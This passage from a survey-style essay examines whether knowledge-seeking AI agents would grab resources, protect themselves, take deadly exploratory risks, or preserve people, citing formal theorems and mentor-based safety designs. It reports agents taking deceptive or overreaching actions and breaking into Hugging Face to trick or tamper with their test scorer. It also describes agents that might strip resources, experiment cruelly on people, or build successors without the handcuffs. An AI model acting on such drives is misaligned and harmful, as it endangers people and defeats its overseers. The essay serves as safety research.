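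A knowledge seeker's drives for equipment and for safety reinforce each other. Suppose the agent with ten steps can again cut its risk from 5 percent per step to 0.1 percent. If it only reads, this raises the knowledge it can expect from 7.6 bits to 9.9, a gain of about 2 bits. If it doubles its sensors eight times first, the figure rises from about 315 bits to 507, a gain of more than 190, because it learns everything in the last two steps and must survive to reach them.

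### When an agent takes resources from a region

In both illustrations, the agent takes nothing from anyone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a formal model of when an agent takes resources from a part of the world whose fate doesn't matter to it. The model's world has a finite number of regions, each in some state. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. More resources make more actions possible, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is a sum of scores, one for the final state of each region. It knows what every action will do and picks a plan with the highest utility.

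The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a plan for a region that returns all the resources the agent puts in and at some point produces more. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make but later generate more than that. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region $i$, and let $u$ be the highest utility it can get from the other regions without using any resources from $i$. If a cheap lunch in $i$ would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere with utility above $u$, every optimal plan extracts resources from $i$. Even if the resources would be useless, some optimal plan still extracts them, as long as doing so doesn't interfere with anything else.

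Caring about the region protects it only up to a point. Let $\Delta u_i$ be the largest difference that the state of region $i$ can make to the agent's utility. The agent still extracts resources whenever they make possible a plan in the other regions whose utility exceeds

$$u+\Delta u_i$$

If the agent can get a utility of 100 from the other regions without these resources and 130 with them, it is certain to take them when the state of region $i$ changes its utility by less than 30.

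Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The proofs are short, but the model helps assess particular replies to the argument. In the model, an agent leaves a region alone only if stripping it would use more resources than it yields, however plentiful resources are elsewhere. This undercuts the reply that a powerful agent would leave people alone because space contains so many resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that stripping the Earth would use more than it yields, as a square meter of land there receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Another reply is that trading with people would serve an agent better than robbing them. In the model, this is true for as long as trade brings in more than force, which may not be long if the agent becomes much stronger than everyone else combined.

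The Bit Universe is a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently scrambles the bit and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit to flip another bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, and bits in some regions count for more. In a region that counts for nothing, it burns every bit, or all but one, provided there are enough 0s elsewhere to spend the energy on. In a region it cares about, it turns bits into 1s or burns them until at most one 0 is left. People who lived in either kind of region and wanted some other pattern would lose it.

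Neither the knowledge seeker nor the survival agent fits this model directly. The model's agent knows everything, so a knowledge seeker would have nothing to learn. A survival agent would know in advance whether its code would survive. If it could already keep its code without a region's resources, it would gain nothing from them, and the condition for the main theorem would not hold. Risk makes a survival agent want more than the minimum resources, but the model contains no risk. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that they can represent self-preservation only crudely, because their agent stands outside the world. They suggest Orseau and Ring's Space-Time Embedded Intelligence as one starting point for a better representation.

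The reasoning still applies, though more loosely. A survival agent takes a resource if having it lowers the risk to its code by more than taking it raises that risk. A knowledge seeker cares about what it can observe in a region, not how the region ends up. Unlike an agent that wants only paperclips, it therefore has a reason to study a region before burning it for fuel, because it may not be able to study the ashes in the same way.

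### Control over the future in Self-AIXI

All of these arguments treat power as a means. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that universal agents also have an intrinsic drive for control. They start from Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions, much as it predicts the environment, rather than working out the best ones as AIXI does. It then takes the action that is best if those predictions are right.

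Hayashi and Takahashi write its choice as

$$\arg\max_a\Big\{Q(a)-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\zeta(a)}\Big\}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the value the agent expects from action $a$, $\zeta(a)$ is the probability it gives to taking $a$, and $\pi^*(a)$ is the probability that an optimal agent would take it. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. In the original Self-AIXI, $\lambda$ is zero and the term is absent.

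They connect this term to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. If an agent has eight buttons and each lights a different lamp, its empowerment is 3 bits. If the buttons are dead, it is zero. Hayashi and Takahashi rearrange a standard approximation, called variational empowerment, into two parts:

$$\text{variational empowerment}=-\sum\text{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\zeta)+\text{empowerment}$$

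The sum, taken over the coming steps, measures how far the agent's predictions of its own actions are from optimal behavior. As the agent learns to act optimally, the sum falls to zero, which raises the total. The paper concludes that an agent that behaves optimally also maximizes empowerment.

The conclusion does not follow from the algebra, because only the last term measures control and the derivation does not show that this term grows. For example, an agent locked in a room where the buttons do nothing can predict its own optimal behavior perfectly, which makes the sum zero even though the agent's empowerment is also zero.

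The proven result is narrower. Hayashi and Takahashi credit earlier work with the proof that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to the best achievable under the mixture, and they argue informally that their extra term does not disturb this convergence. The term contains the optimal policy, which the agent does not yet know. They also describe $\lambda$ as positive in one passage and negative in another. If $\lambda$ is positive, the formula penalizes the actions that an optimal agent would take more often than Self-AIXI expects to.

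The paper supports its claim about power-seeking with an argument but no experiments. If two regions offer the same immediate reward, an empowerment-seeking agent prefers the one that allows many more actions. This holds for an agent designed to seek empowerment, but it does not show that every universal agent does so. The paper adds that the same concerns apply to an "AI scientist" motivated purely by intellectual curiosity.

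Curiosity and control are different, however. An agent with eight buttons whose effects it already knows has 3 bits of empowerment but nothing to learn from pressing them. It could learn a lot by watching an unfamiliar comet, even though it cannot influence the comet. An information seeker would therefore leave the buttons to watch the comet, and would want control over its telescope only as a means of observing.

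### What the sceptics dispute

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects to inferring that an agent will do something because it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power so strongly that they would permanently disempower humanity.

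Thorstad finds the resource theorems unsurprising, since an agent that cares nothing for people will not treat them well. He compares this to how he treats coffee beans, which he cares little for and grinds every morning. In the Bit Universe, the designers presumably choose how much each region counts, so they could give the human region a large weight. He also suggests limiting how much utility an agent can get, making it averse to risk, or scaling down the utility of an act that people would probably judge catastrophic.

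Thorstad also criticizes a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). An agent that gets shut down stays in one state forever, while a running agent can still reach many states, so most ways of assigning rewards to states favor staying on. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting implies that most agents would choose to go there. A clever agent might see that these states are much alike, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do. If the agent would not see this, designers could easily keep it harmless by giving it a Dreamland to enter.

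Tarsney is more sympathetic to the argument from drives. He treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, whether with certainty or with some probability. He proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer an option that offers everything another option does and more. But real choices usually involve giving up some possibilities for others, and he proves that if the agent's goals are unknown, no ranking of options by power can predict the more likely choice in every such case.

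His proof uses a pair of options like these. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one gets utility 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is happy with only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option gives an agent more useful power therefore depends on which outcomes it is happy with.

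### The objections when the goal is known

Some of these objections don't hold for the knowledge seeker and the survival agent, because their goals are known. A survival agent avoids permanent deletion, which we can tell without counting states. It would enter Dreamland if its code were safer there. A knowledge seeker would enter only if it expected to learn more inside than outside, and it would learn very little by counting sheep there.

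The missing ranking is no longer a problem either. If the survival agent's code is intact in three of Tarsney's four outcomes, it chooses to rule out the fourth, and if its code is intact in only one, it makes that outcome more likely. Anyone who knows the goal and the situation can calculate the choice, but the result holds only for that situation.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume agents with little moral understanding or motivation. A pure knowledge seeker might predict human moral judgments perfectly, but its utility function gives them no weight, so it lacks moral motivation by definition. His doubt that an advanced system would have such a simple goal still applies to real machines.

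His proposed remedies mostly change the goal, and they suit some knowledge seekers better than others. The utility of Ring and Orseau's agent always lies between −1 and 0, so knowledge can raise it by at most 1. If the designer subtracts 2 whenever people come to serious harm, no discovery can make up for harm that is sure to happen, although the agent might still accept a small chance of it. An agent that counts bits would accept the same penalty for a discovery of more than 2 bits. The designer also has to describe harm correctly. Otherwise the agent may care about people the way the Bit Universe agent cares about a region, and rearrange their world to suit its own description.

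Shortening the agent's horizon weakens its drives to acquire resources and protect itself without changing its goal. An agent that looks only one step ahead never builds a sensor, because it learns nothing during the step spent building. It would also be bad at science, since it would never prepare an experiment that took two steps to set up.

The objection about degree still holds, because an agent can want more resources without trying to take everything. How far it goes depends on what it still has to gain and who can stop it. Tarsney expects the general argument to predict little in a world of many competing powers, where a bid for power is risky and closes off other possibilities, but much more when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power. He also points out that power need not come at anyone's expense. If each member of a group would go along with whatever pizza another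 suggested, every one of them has complete power over the order. Knowledge, unlike fuel, is easy to share in this way, because one agent can learn a fact without using it up for others.

Current AI systems provide some support for the sceptics. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had not been built as knowledge seekers broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes METR's August investigation, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining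 the break-in was to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

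## Exploration that cannot be undone

A knowledge-seeking agent can also do harm through its experiments, without gathering any resources first. Orseau defined the goal of his 2011 agent as simply to explore its world entirely, and damage does not count against that goal. The agent's utility depends on what it observes, so destroying an object reduces that utility only if the agent could still have learned from the object.

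Suppose an agent can learn 7 bits from a unique meteorite, 3 by examining the surface and 4 by grinding the stone to powder. Grinding first would destroy the 3 bits on the surface, so an agent with enough time examines the surface carefully and then grinds the stone to get all 7. If a scanner could reveal the same 4 bits and leave the stone whole, the agent would have no preference between the scanner and the grinder.

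### A button that may end all observation

The agent treats its own future in the same way. Suppose an information-seeking agent thinks that pressing a button has a 10 percent chance of blanking its screen forever. Otherwise, the button will safely open a door with 2 bits of information behind it. The agent can learn another 10 bits elsewhere, but it must first decide whether to press the button.

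Pressing the button settles whether it is deadly, and the agent has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that. With 90 percent probability, it then goes on to learn the other 12 bits. Pressing is therefore worth

$$0.47+0.9\times12\approx11.3\text{ bits}$$

and leaving the button alone is worth 10, so the agent presses it. If there is nothing behind the door, pressing is worth 0.47 + 0.9 × 10, or about 9.5 bits, and the agent refrains. It would take only 0.6 bits behind the door to change that. With 2 bits there, the agent would accept a risk of up to about 23 percent.

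A very small risk of death can itself give the agent a reason to press the button, even if there is nothing behind the door. If the button has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being deadly, pressing it reduces the agent's expected later learning by 0.01 bits. The agent expects to gain slightly more, about 0.011 bits, from finding out whether it is deadly, so it presses the button.

Orseau and colleagues proved that the information seeker avoids inescapable traps. Their theorem applies to an agent that is sure the button is deadly, because pressing it is then worth nothing. An agent may still take a 10 percent risk of entering a trap if the possible discoveries are valuable enough.

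The agent's caution also depends on having something left to learn elsewhere. If the button stays available, the best plan is to collect the 10 safe bits first and press the button last, for a total value of about 12.3 bits. Once it has collected the safe bits, the agent would press even if the risk were 99 percent, because pressing would be worth about 0.1 bits and refraining none.

Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker accepts less risk for the same discovery. Its utility is minus the prior weight of the hypotheses it has not ruled out, and if it dies, it has ruled out none of those in which the button is deadly. These hold a tenth of the weight, and the agent dies a tenth of the time, so pressing leaves an average weight of about 0.01. Learning the 10 safe bits instead leaves only 0.001. This agent presses only if the risk is below about 2.7 percent, but it cares no more than the information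 seeker does about anything else the button might destroy.

### Bursts of curiosity in a reward agent

AIXI, by contrast, can stop exploring too early. One remedy is to have a reward-maximizing agent seek information some of the time.

Exploring at random is simpler, but it does not work in every computable environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* considers an agent that takes a random action with probability 1/t at step t. If something important appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent can expect to explore at only about one of those steps in its whole life.

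Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, defined in his 2013 doctoral thesis, explores when it expects to learn enough from doing so. As Leike and Hutter describe the rule, the agent calculates how much information it could expect to gain within its effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, it follows the information seeker's plan for that whole period. Otherwise, it follows the reward-maximizing plan for one step. Then it repeats the calculation.

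The effective horizon is the number of steps ahead that account for all but a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the weight the agent gives to the future. If each reward counts nine-tenths as much as the one before and $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.05, the effective horizon is 29 steps. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so less and less information is enough to start a burst of exploration.

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including noisy ones, provided its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age. In the proof, when the agent pursues reward, it has little left to learn about any plan within its horizon, so its choices approach the best available. Its bursts of exploration take up a share of its time that shrinks to zero, so its average performance converges to the best achievable. Leike and Hutter doubted that an ordinary computer could approximate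 the original BayesExp even in the limit, so they designed a version that uses near-optimal plans and can be approximated in the limit.

Guarantees about behavior in the limit do not bound how long learning takes. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) addresses this by combining a Bayesian reward agent with an exploring policy. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the combination learns about as quickly as any method can in the worst case, and that it adapts when the environment is easier.

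### Inq's expeditions

BayesExp meets only the weak version of asymptotic optimality, which allows mistakes as long as they become ever rarer. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduced Inq, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which meets the strong version. Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 proof that no agent can meet the strong version applies only to agents whose history fully determines their actions, and Inq chooses partly at random.

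Randomness helps because it lets an agent explore less and less often without ever stopping. If the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores about 14 times in its first million steps and infinitely many times overall.

Inq considers plans of every length, which Cohen and colleagues call expeditions. An expedition of $m$ steps is the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain. At each step, Inq considers expeditions that start now and expeditions that it could have started earlier and would still be on. It takes the next action of any particular expedition with probability

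$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,G\right\}$$

where $G$ is the information gain the expedition promised at its start and $\eta$ is a number the designer chooses. If it selects no expedition, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. The first term keeps all these probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It limits a one-step expedition to a probability of 1/2 and a ten-step expedition to 1/1,100.

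Inq never commits to finishing an expedition, so it has to select a ten-step expedition ten times in a row to complete it. The chance of that is at most about 1 in 10³⁰. But if Inq always had to finish, its expected reward would drop sharply whenever it began a long expedition, and its performance would never converge.

The guarantee requires a bounded horizon, meaning the agent does not become ever more farsighted with age. It also requires a prior with finite entropy, which Cohen and colleagues obtain by making the weights shrink slightly faster with program length than AIXI's do. The agent can then gain only a finite amount of information, so with probability 1 its chance of exploring falls to zero. By that point, the agent has little left to learn from any plan within its horizon, so it can predict their results and choose the best.

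Cohen and colleagues tested Inq in mazes like the ones Aslanides used, with one reward dispenser. On a 10-by-10 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and a Thompson sampling agent, which picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probabilities, and acts for a while as though it were true. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq again did about as well as BayesExp but beat Thompson sampling. The mazes contained no traps, so they tested Inq's exploration only in settings where exploring is safe.

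### The incapacitation theorem

The same three researchers then asked what happens to such agents in dangerous environments. Much research on learning from reward assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* proves that without this assumption, an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal is almost certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated.

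The theorem covers any event that either happens or does not happen in the agent's infinite history. An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to some recognizable kind of situation where a fixed plan would cause the event within a fixed number of steps, with at least some fixed positive probability. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible. For example, a robot's destruction remains accessible if the robot passes a cliff every day, because it can always jump, but becomes inaccessible if someone locks the robot in a padded room forever.

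The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value does not approach the maximum of 1. Value here is the average reward the agent can expect, with nearer steps counting more. The agent may still receive the maximum reward at infinitely many steps. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

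The proof compares two worlds, as Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 proof did. Suppose the agent tries some plan 50 times and then never again, even though the situation that allows it keeps recurring. In a second computable world, identical until then, the 51st attempt brings the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt there either, so it always falls short of the best achievable reward. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often if the situation keeps recurring.

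If each attempt has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has at most a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000. It can avoid these odds only if the dangerous plan becomes unavailable.

The paper calls this escape "incapacitation" because an agent with broad abilities in the real world would normally be able to destroy itself. It draws a comparison with psychiatric hospitals, where staff know that a patient could use a pen for self-harm. The word would be misleading for a chess program, which loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself.

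A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents: an event either happens or stops being regularly available, meaning available at a positive share of all steps. The results for the existing designs, BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, do not require the assumption about heaven.

The same theorem applies to events other than destruction, as long as they show up in the agent's observations. For example, if the agent always has some plan that might flood a town, it will eventually flood the town. A single untested possibility of great reward is enough to lead it to do so, even if it has no hostility toward the town.

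### Whether the theorem covers knowledge seekers

The theorem is about agents that eventually collect the best achievable reward, so it does not cover a pure knowledge seeker. The proof does not transfer directly either, because it requires a second world in which one more attempt yields the maximum reward forever, and an information seeker with a finite-entropy prior cannot keep gaining information at a steady rate forever.

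This offers little reassurance, because BayesExp and Inq explore deliberately by following an information seeker's plans, which are enough to get them destroyed or incapacitated. A pure information seeker has less reason to repeat an experiment whose result it already knows, but in the button example it still presses the button once, and that may be enough to destroy or incapacitate it.

### Is the standard too strong?

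The theorem could be taken as a reason to abandon asymptotic optimality rather than as bad news about exploration. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from a great height would let him fly. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to settle the question.

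In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the result, one commenter objected that the standard requires an agent to perform well in every computable universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow, while people can do well without preparing for that. Cohen replied that people are only fairly sure the laws will not change, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty an agent must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

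Another commenter asked why the paper does not simply recommend Bayes-optimal agents, which weigh the expected benefits of exploring against the risks. AIXI is such an agent, and the paper grants that its tendency to stop exploring looks reasonable in a dangerous world, though Orseau had treated it as a defect.

Cohen answered that Bayes-optimality guarantees very little, because almost any behavior is optimal for some universal prior. An agent with a dogmatic prior might never touch an unfamiliar switch, or it might flip every one if its prior leads it to expect large rewards. Bayes-optimality therefore doesn't ensure that an agent balances learning and safety well.

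Both sides seem right. Asymptotic optimality is too strong to require of an agent that has to survive, since the agent fails the standard if it leaves even one possibility untested, however far-fetched. But replacing it with Bayes-optimality makes safety depend entirely on the prior, and nobody knows how to write a prior that is right about every danger that matters.

A third commenter suggested comparing an agent only with the best performer in some limited class. But most natural classes, such as all fast algorithms, include a member that chooses the best actions by luck. Cohen's own proposal uses this kind of comparison, requiring the agent to do at least as well as a particular mentor.

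### Mentee

Cohen says "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it," and recommends leaving it to a person or something else the designer trusts. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* introduces Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. BoMAI, another agent from Cohen's group, also explores only through a mentor.

Mentee pursues reward most of the time but sometimes lets a mentor choose the next action. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions, either about the environment or about how the mentor behaves. Its probability of deferring is similar to Inq's probability of exploring, except that Inq explores by following the most informative plan instead of a mentor. The mentor need not be an expert at the task but must avoid dangerous actions.

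The paper proves that, for a bounded horizon, the probability that Mentee hands over control falls to zero, and that in the limit its expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's. The first result again follows from a finite-entropy prior. The second holds because Mentee eventually predicts correctly what would happen if the mentor took over. If the mentor's policy were better, Mentee would predict that and change its behavior. Mentee may also surpass the mentor, which an agent that only imitates cannot be expected to do.

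Mentee explores safely, but when it pursues reward, it may still do something disastrous because it has drawn a wrong conclusion from what it has seen. The paper acknowledges that it does not guarantee the agent's overall safety.

In the experiment, the agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every later step. Each dispenser was at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with 75 percent probability. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random.

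Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor for about 6.7 percent of its steps, plus or minus 2.5 percentage points.

Beating the other agents was easy for Mentee, because only it had help from a mentor who knew where the traps were. Its lead over the mentor is more informative, because the mentor wandered at random and Mentee had to learn for itself that dispensers were worth returning to. The reported results come from one random seed, but other seeds gave similar results.

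Having a mentor explore on the agent's behalf is a natural remedy when the agent explores in order to do something else. A pure knowledge seeker would have nothing left to do, because exploring is its whole goal. A designer could instead restrict it to experiments a mentor has approved, but it would then have a reason to influence the mentor's decisions.

### Golden Handcuffs

Mentee's remaining weakness is that it may take unprecedented actions between the mentor's turns. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) try to prevent such actions in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent has one or more trusted mentors, which may be people or other AI systems.

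The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward could be as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it expects more of the same in familiar situations. It then avoids trying anything new because it believes it has little to gain and a great deal to lose.

If the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over for that step. Suppose L is 999. If the agent thinks there is a chance $q$ of receiving −999 at every step from now on, its expected value is at most $1-1000q$, so a chance of 0.2 percent is enough to bring in the mentor.

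New events produce such doubts because the agent considers every computable world. Suppose it has never opened a certain valve. One hypothesis describes a world that matches the real one until someone first opens the valve, after which every reward is −L. Nothing the agent has observed contradicts this hypothesis. It also has a fair amount of weight if a short program can recognize the event, because each additional bit of program length only halves the weight.

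Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell whether event $E$ has just happened. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

$$L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$$

for some constant $C$, the agent never causes $E$ when it is pursuing reward until a mentor has caused it first. With a larger L, one precedent is not enough. If L is a thousand times this minimum, mentors must be responsible for the first 36 occurrences.

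The proof is not useful for events that are hard to describe. If a program needs 1,000 bits to recognize a particular disaster, L has to be larger than 10³⁰⁰. This matters if the disasters people care about have no short description, and harm to people may not have one. The value of $C$ is also unknown, so a designer cannot calculate a safe L from the formula.

To make sure the agent learns, a mentor also takes over at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step t, and keeps control for a period that slowly lengthens as t grows. The agent then performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at all but a vanishing share of steps. The number of exceptions among the first T steps grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$.

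Mentors can still have a lot of work to do even if their involvement vanishes in the limit. If each reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, then around step one million a mentor takes over with a probability of 1 percent and stays for about 230 steps. These random takeovers alone take up about 70 percent of the agent's time. Around step one billion, they still take up about a quarter.

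The takeovers for safety add to this. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of these takeovers is finite, with an upper bound proportional to L. If L is 999, the discount is the same and the true environment has prior weight $2^{-1000}$, the bound is about 69 million steps. The actual number could be far lower, but a designer who raises L for safety should expect to need the mentors more.

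The agent also cannot distinguish good novelties from bad ones. If success requires something simple that no mentor has ever done, the agent will not do it. This severely restricts an agent meant to make discoveries, and avoiding novelty is almost the opposite of a knowledge seeker's goal.

Ebtekar and Cohen list other limitations. No computer can run the agent exactly, they have not tested it in experiments, and its safety depends on the mentors never causing the disaster themselves. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to control even after taking over the original.

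## Whether a curious machine would preserve people

Mentee and the handcuffed agent are safer because they explore less. Elon Musk has proposed nearly the opposite, an AI so curious about the universe that it would keep people alive to learn from them.

### Musk's claim

Musk gave an early version of the idea in April 2023, when he told Fox News that he was working on an alternative to ChatGPT called TruthGPT. As The Decoder (2023) reports, he argued that an AI interested in the universe would be unlikely to eradicate people, because they are an interesting part of it. He compared this to people leaving chimpanzees alive.

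In July 2023, Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI and presented the idea as its safety plan. At one launch event, according to TechCentral, he said that xAI would aim for a "maximally curious" AI instead of explicitly programming morality into one. At another, Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity.

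Musk has never presented this as a guarantee. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind and wanted to be there to see it even if it was not.

Musk set out the argument more fully in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and he argued that an AI with that mission has to be curious and exist. It should therefore want intelligence to last longer and take more forms. It should also want to know what becomes of humanity, which it can find out only if humanity continues. Musk did not expect people to control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are, so he was relying on its values.

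He repeated the idea in October, in a conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson. In Huxiu's edited Chinese version, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he suggests that a curious AI would regard human civilization as a valuable sample of evolution and would treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, observing them from a distance.

By December 2026, Musk was also giving reasons to preserve people that do not depend on their being interesting. In an interview covered by IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026), he argued that people could serve as a safeguard if digital minds proved unreliable. Another Chinese version of that interview, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), adds a proposal that AI could aim to maximize humanity's collective freedom of action, which is not a knowledge-seeking goal.

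### The case for keeping people

Musk and his critics both argue informally, so how an information-seeking agent would treat people has to be inferred from its definition. Such an agent values an action by how much it expects the action to reduce its uncertainty about its environment.

The definition gives a knowledge-seeking agent a reason to preserve people. People keep inventing languages, machines and institutions, whereas a meteorite holds a fixed stock of facts, and nobody could recreate a lost society exactly. Suppose a living population would teach the agent 1 bit per step for 1,000 steps, while taking the population apart would yield 500 bits at once and nothing afterwards. An agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead and counts every step equally would keep the population. An agent with limited computing power has a further reason to do so, because it may later think of questions that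 only living people could answer.

People also take up matter that the agent could use for something else. Patel told Musk that people may be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would give the AI only a tiny number of extra robots, all much like the existing ones, and that it would lose everything it could have learned from people.

That is probably the best reply anyone has made in defense of the curious machine, but whether it works depends on how quickly the benefit of extra equipment diminishes. Suppose people occupy one of the million units of matter an agent controls, and each doubling of its equipment adds 100 bits to what it will learn. Converting the people's unit would add only about 0.00014 bits, so the agent would keep people if they could teach it more than that. But if every unit adds 100 bits, because each new instrument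 can study something different, the agent would keep people only if they could teach it more than 100 bits. Musk assumes that the extra robots would be copies of one another, but a curious AI would have no reason to build them that way.

His reply also assumes that the AI already controls far more matter than people occupy. If the AI has not yet left Earth, people and their farmland would take up a large share of the land it could use.

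Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. They make this claim in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, without a calculation to support it. The words "happy, healthy and free" matter because Musk's argument is only about whether people exist, and an agent could preserve them without caring how they live.

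### Alexander's objections

The writer Scott Alexander made that point within days of the launch. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but that their curiosity does the flies little good. He sympathizes with Musk's objection that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use, and he agrees that there is something creepy about building in one culture's values. He also thinks that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, but that this goal alone could not make it safe.

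One of his objections is that interest runs out. He writes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before drowning.

The formal definition supports him here. Suppose an information seeker wants to know what share of people would accept a certain offer, and initially considers every share equally likely. Asking a thousand random people teaches it about 4.4 bits. Asking the other eight billion would add about 11 bits, or little more than a billionth of a bit per person. For a question like this, the agent needs a sample and has almost no use for the rest of the population.

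People differ in far more than one way, and nobody could work out one person's memories by questioning another, so an agent could learn much more from a whole population than this example suggests. But the agent might be able to copy that information. Alexander suggests that an AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then simulate people, perhaps as crudely as the computer game SimCity simulates its citizens. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals because they were inconvenient, and eventually lose interest in the simulations too.

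Simulation is a less complete substitute than he implies. A universal agent would learn nothing from a simulation, because it can already work out the consequences of everything it knows. An agent with limited computing power could learn from one, but errors in the scan would carry over into the results, and comparing the results with living people is an obvious way to catch them. This gives the agent a reason to keep some people, though it might need only a few thousand.

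A knowledge-seeking agent that preserved people might not treat them well. Alexander imagines an AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer for comparison. An experiment's information gain depends on how uncertain its result is, not on whether it is kind. An agent that is already almost sure how people fare when they are well fed and free would learn little from testing it again. It would learn much more from a decisive test between two equally likely theories about how people would respond to a cruelty nobody has tried. People have avoided many experiments because they would be cruel, so cruel experiments are likely to be among the most informative ones left.

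An agent that wanted to know how societies develop without interference would have to leave people alone, which fits Musk's picture of the nature reserve. But the reserve would only need to be large enough to answer the question, and the agent would have no reason to prevent a famine inside it.

### Chimpanzees and rocks

Patel pointed out that people are trying to understand the universe but are not expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk answered that people have created protected areas for them and chosen not to exterminate them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the people who protect chimpanzees often do so out of sympathy or because they think extinction is wrong, and an agent that wanted only knowledge would have neither motive.

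Musk himself has imagined an advanced intelligence with little interest in people. Noticias' *La extraña teoría de Elon Musk sobre los extraterrestres* quotes him speculating that aliens may find humanity too primitive to visit and glance at it as sailors might look at an island of chimpanzees. If so, being more interesting than rocks would not be enough to hold their attention.

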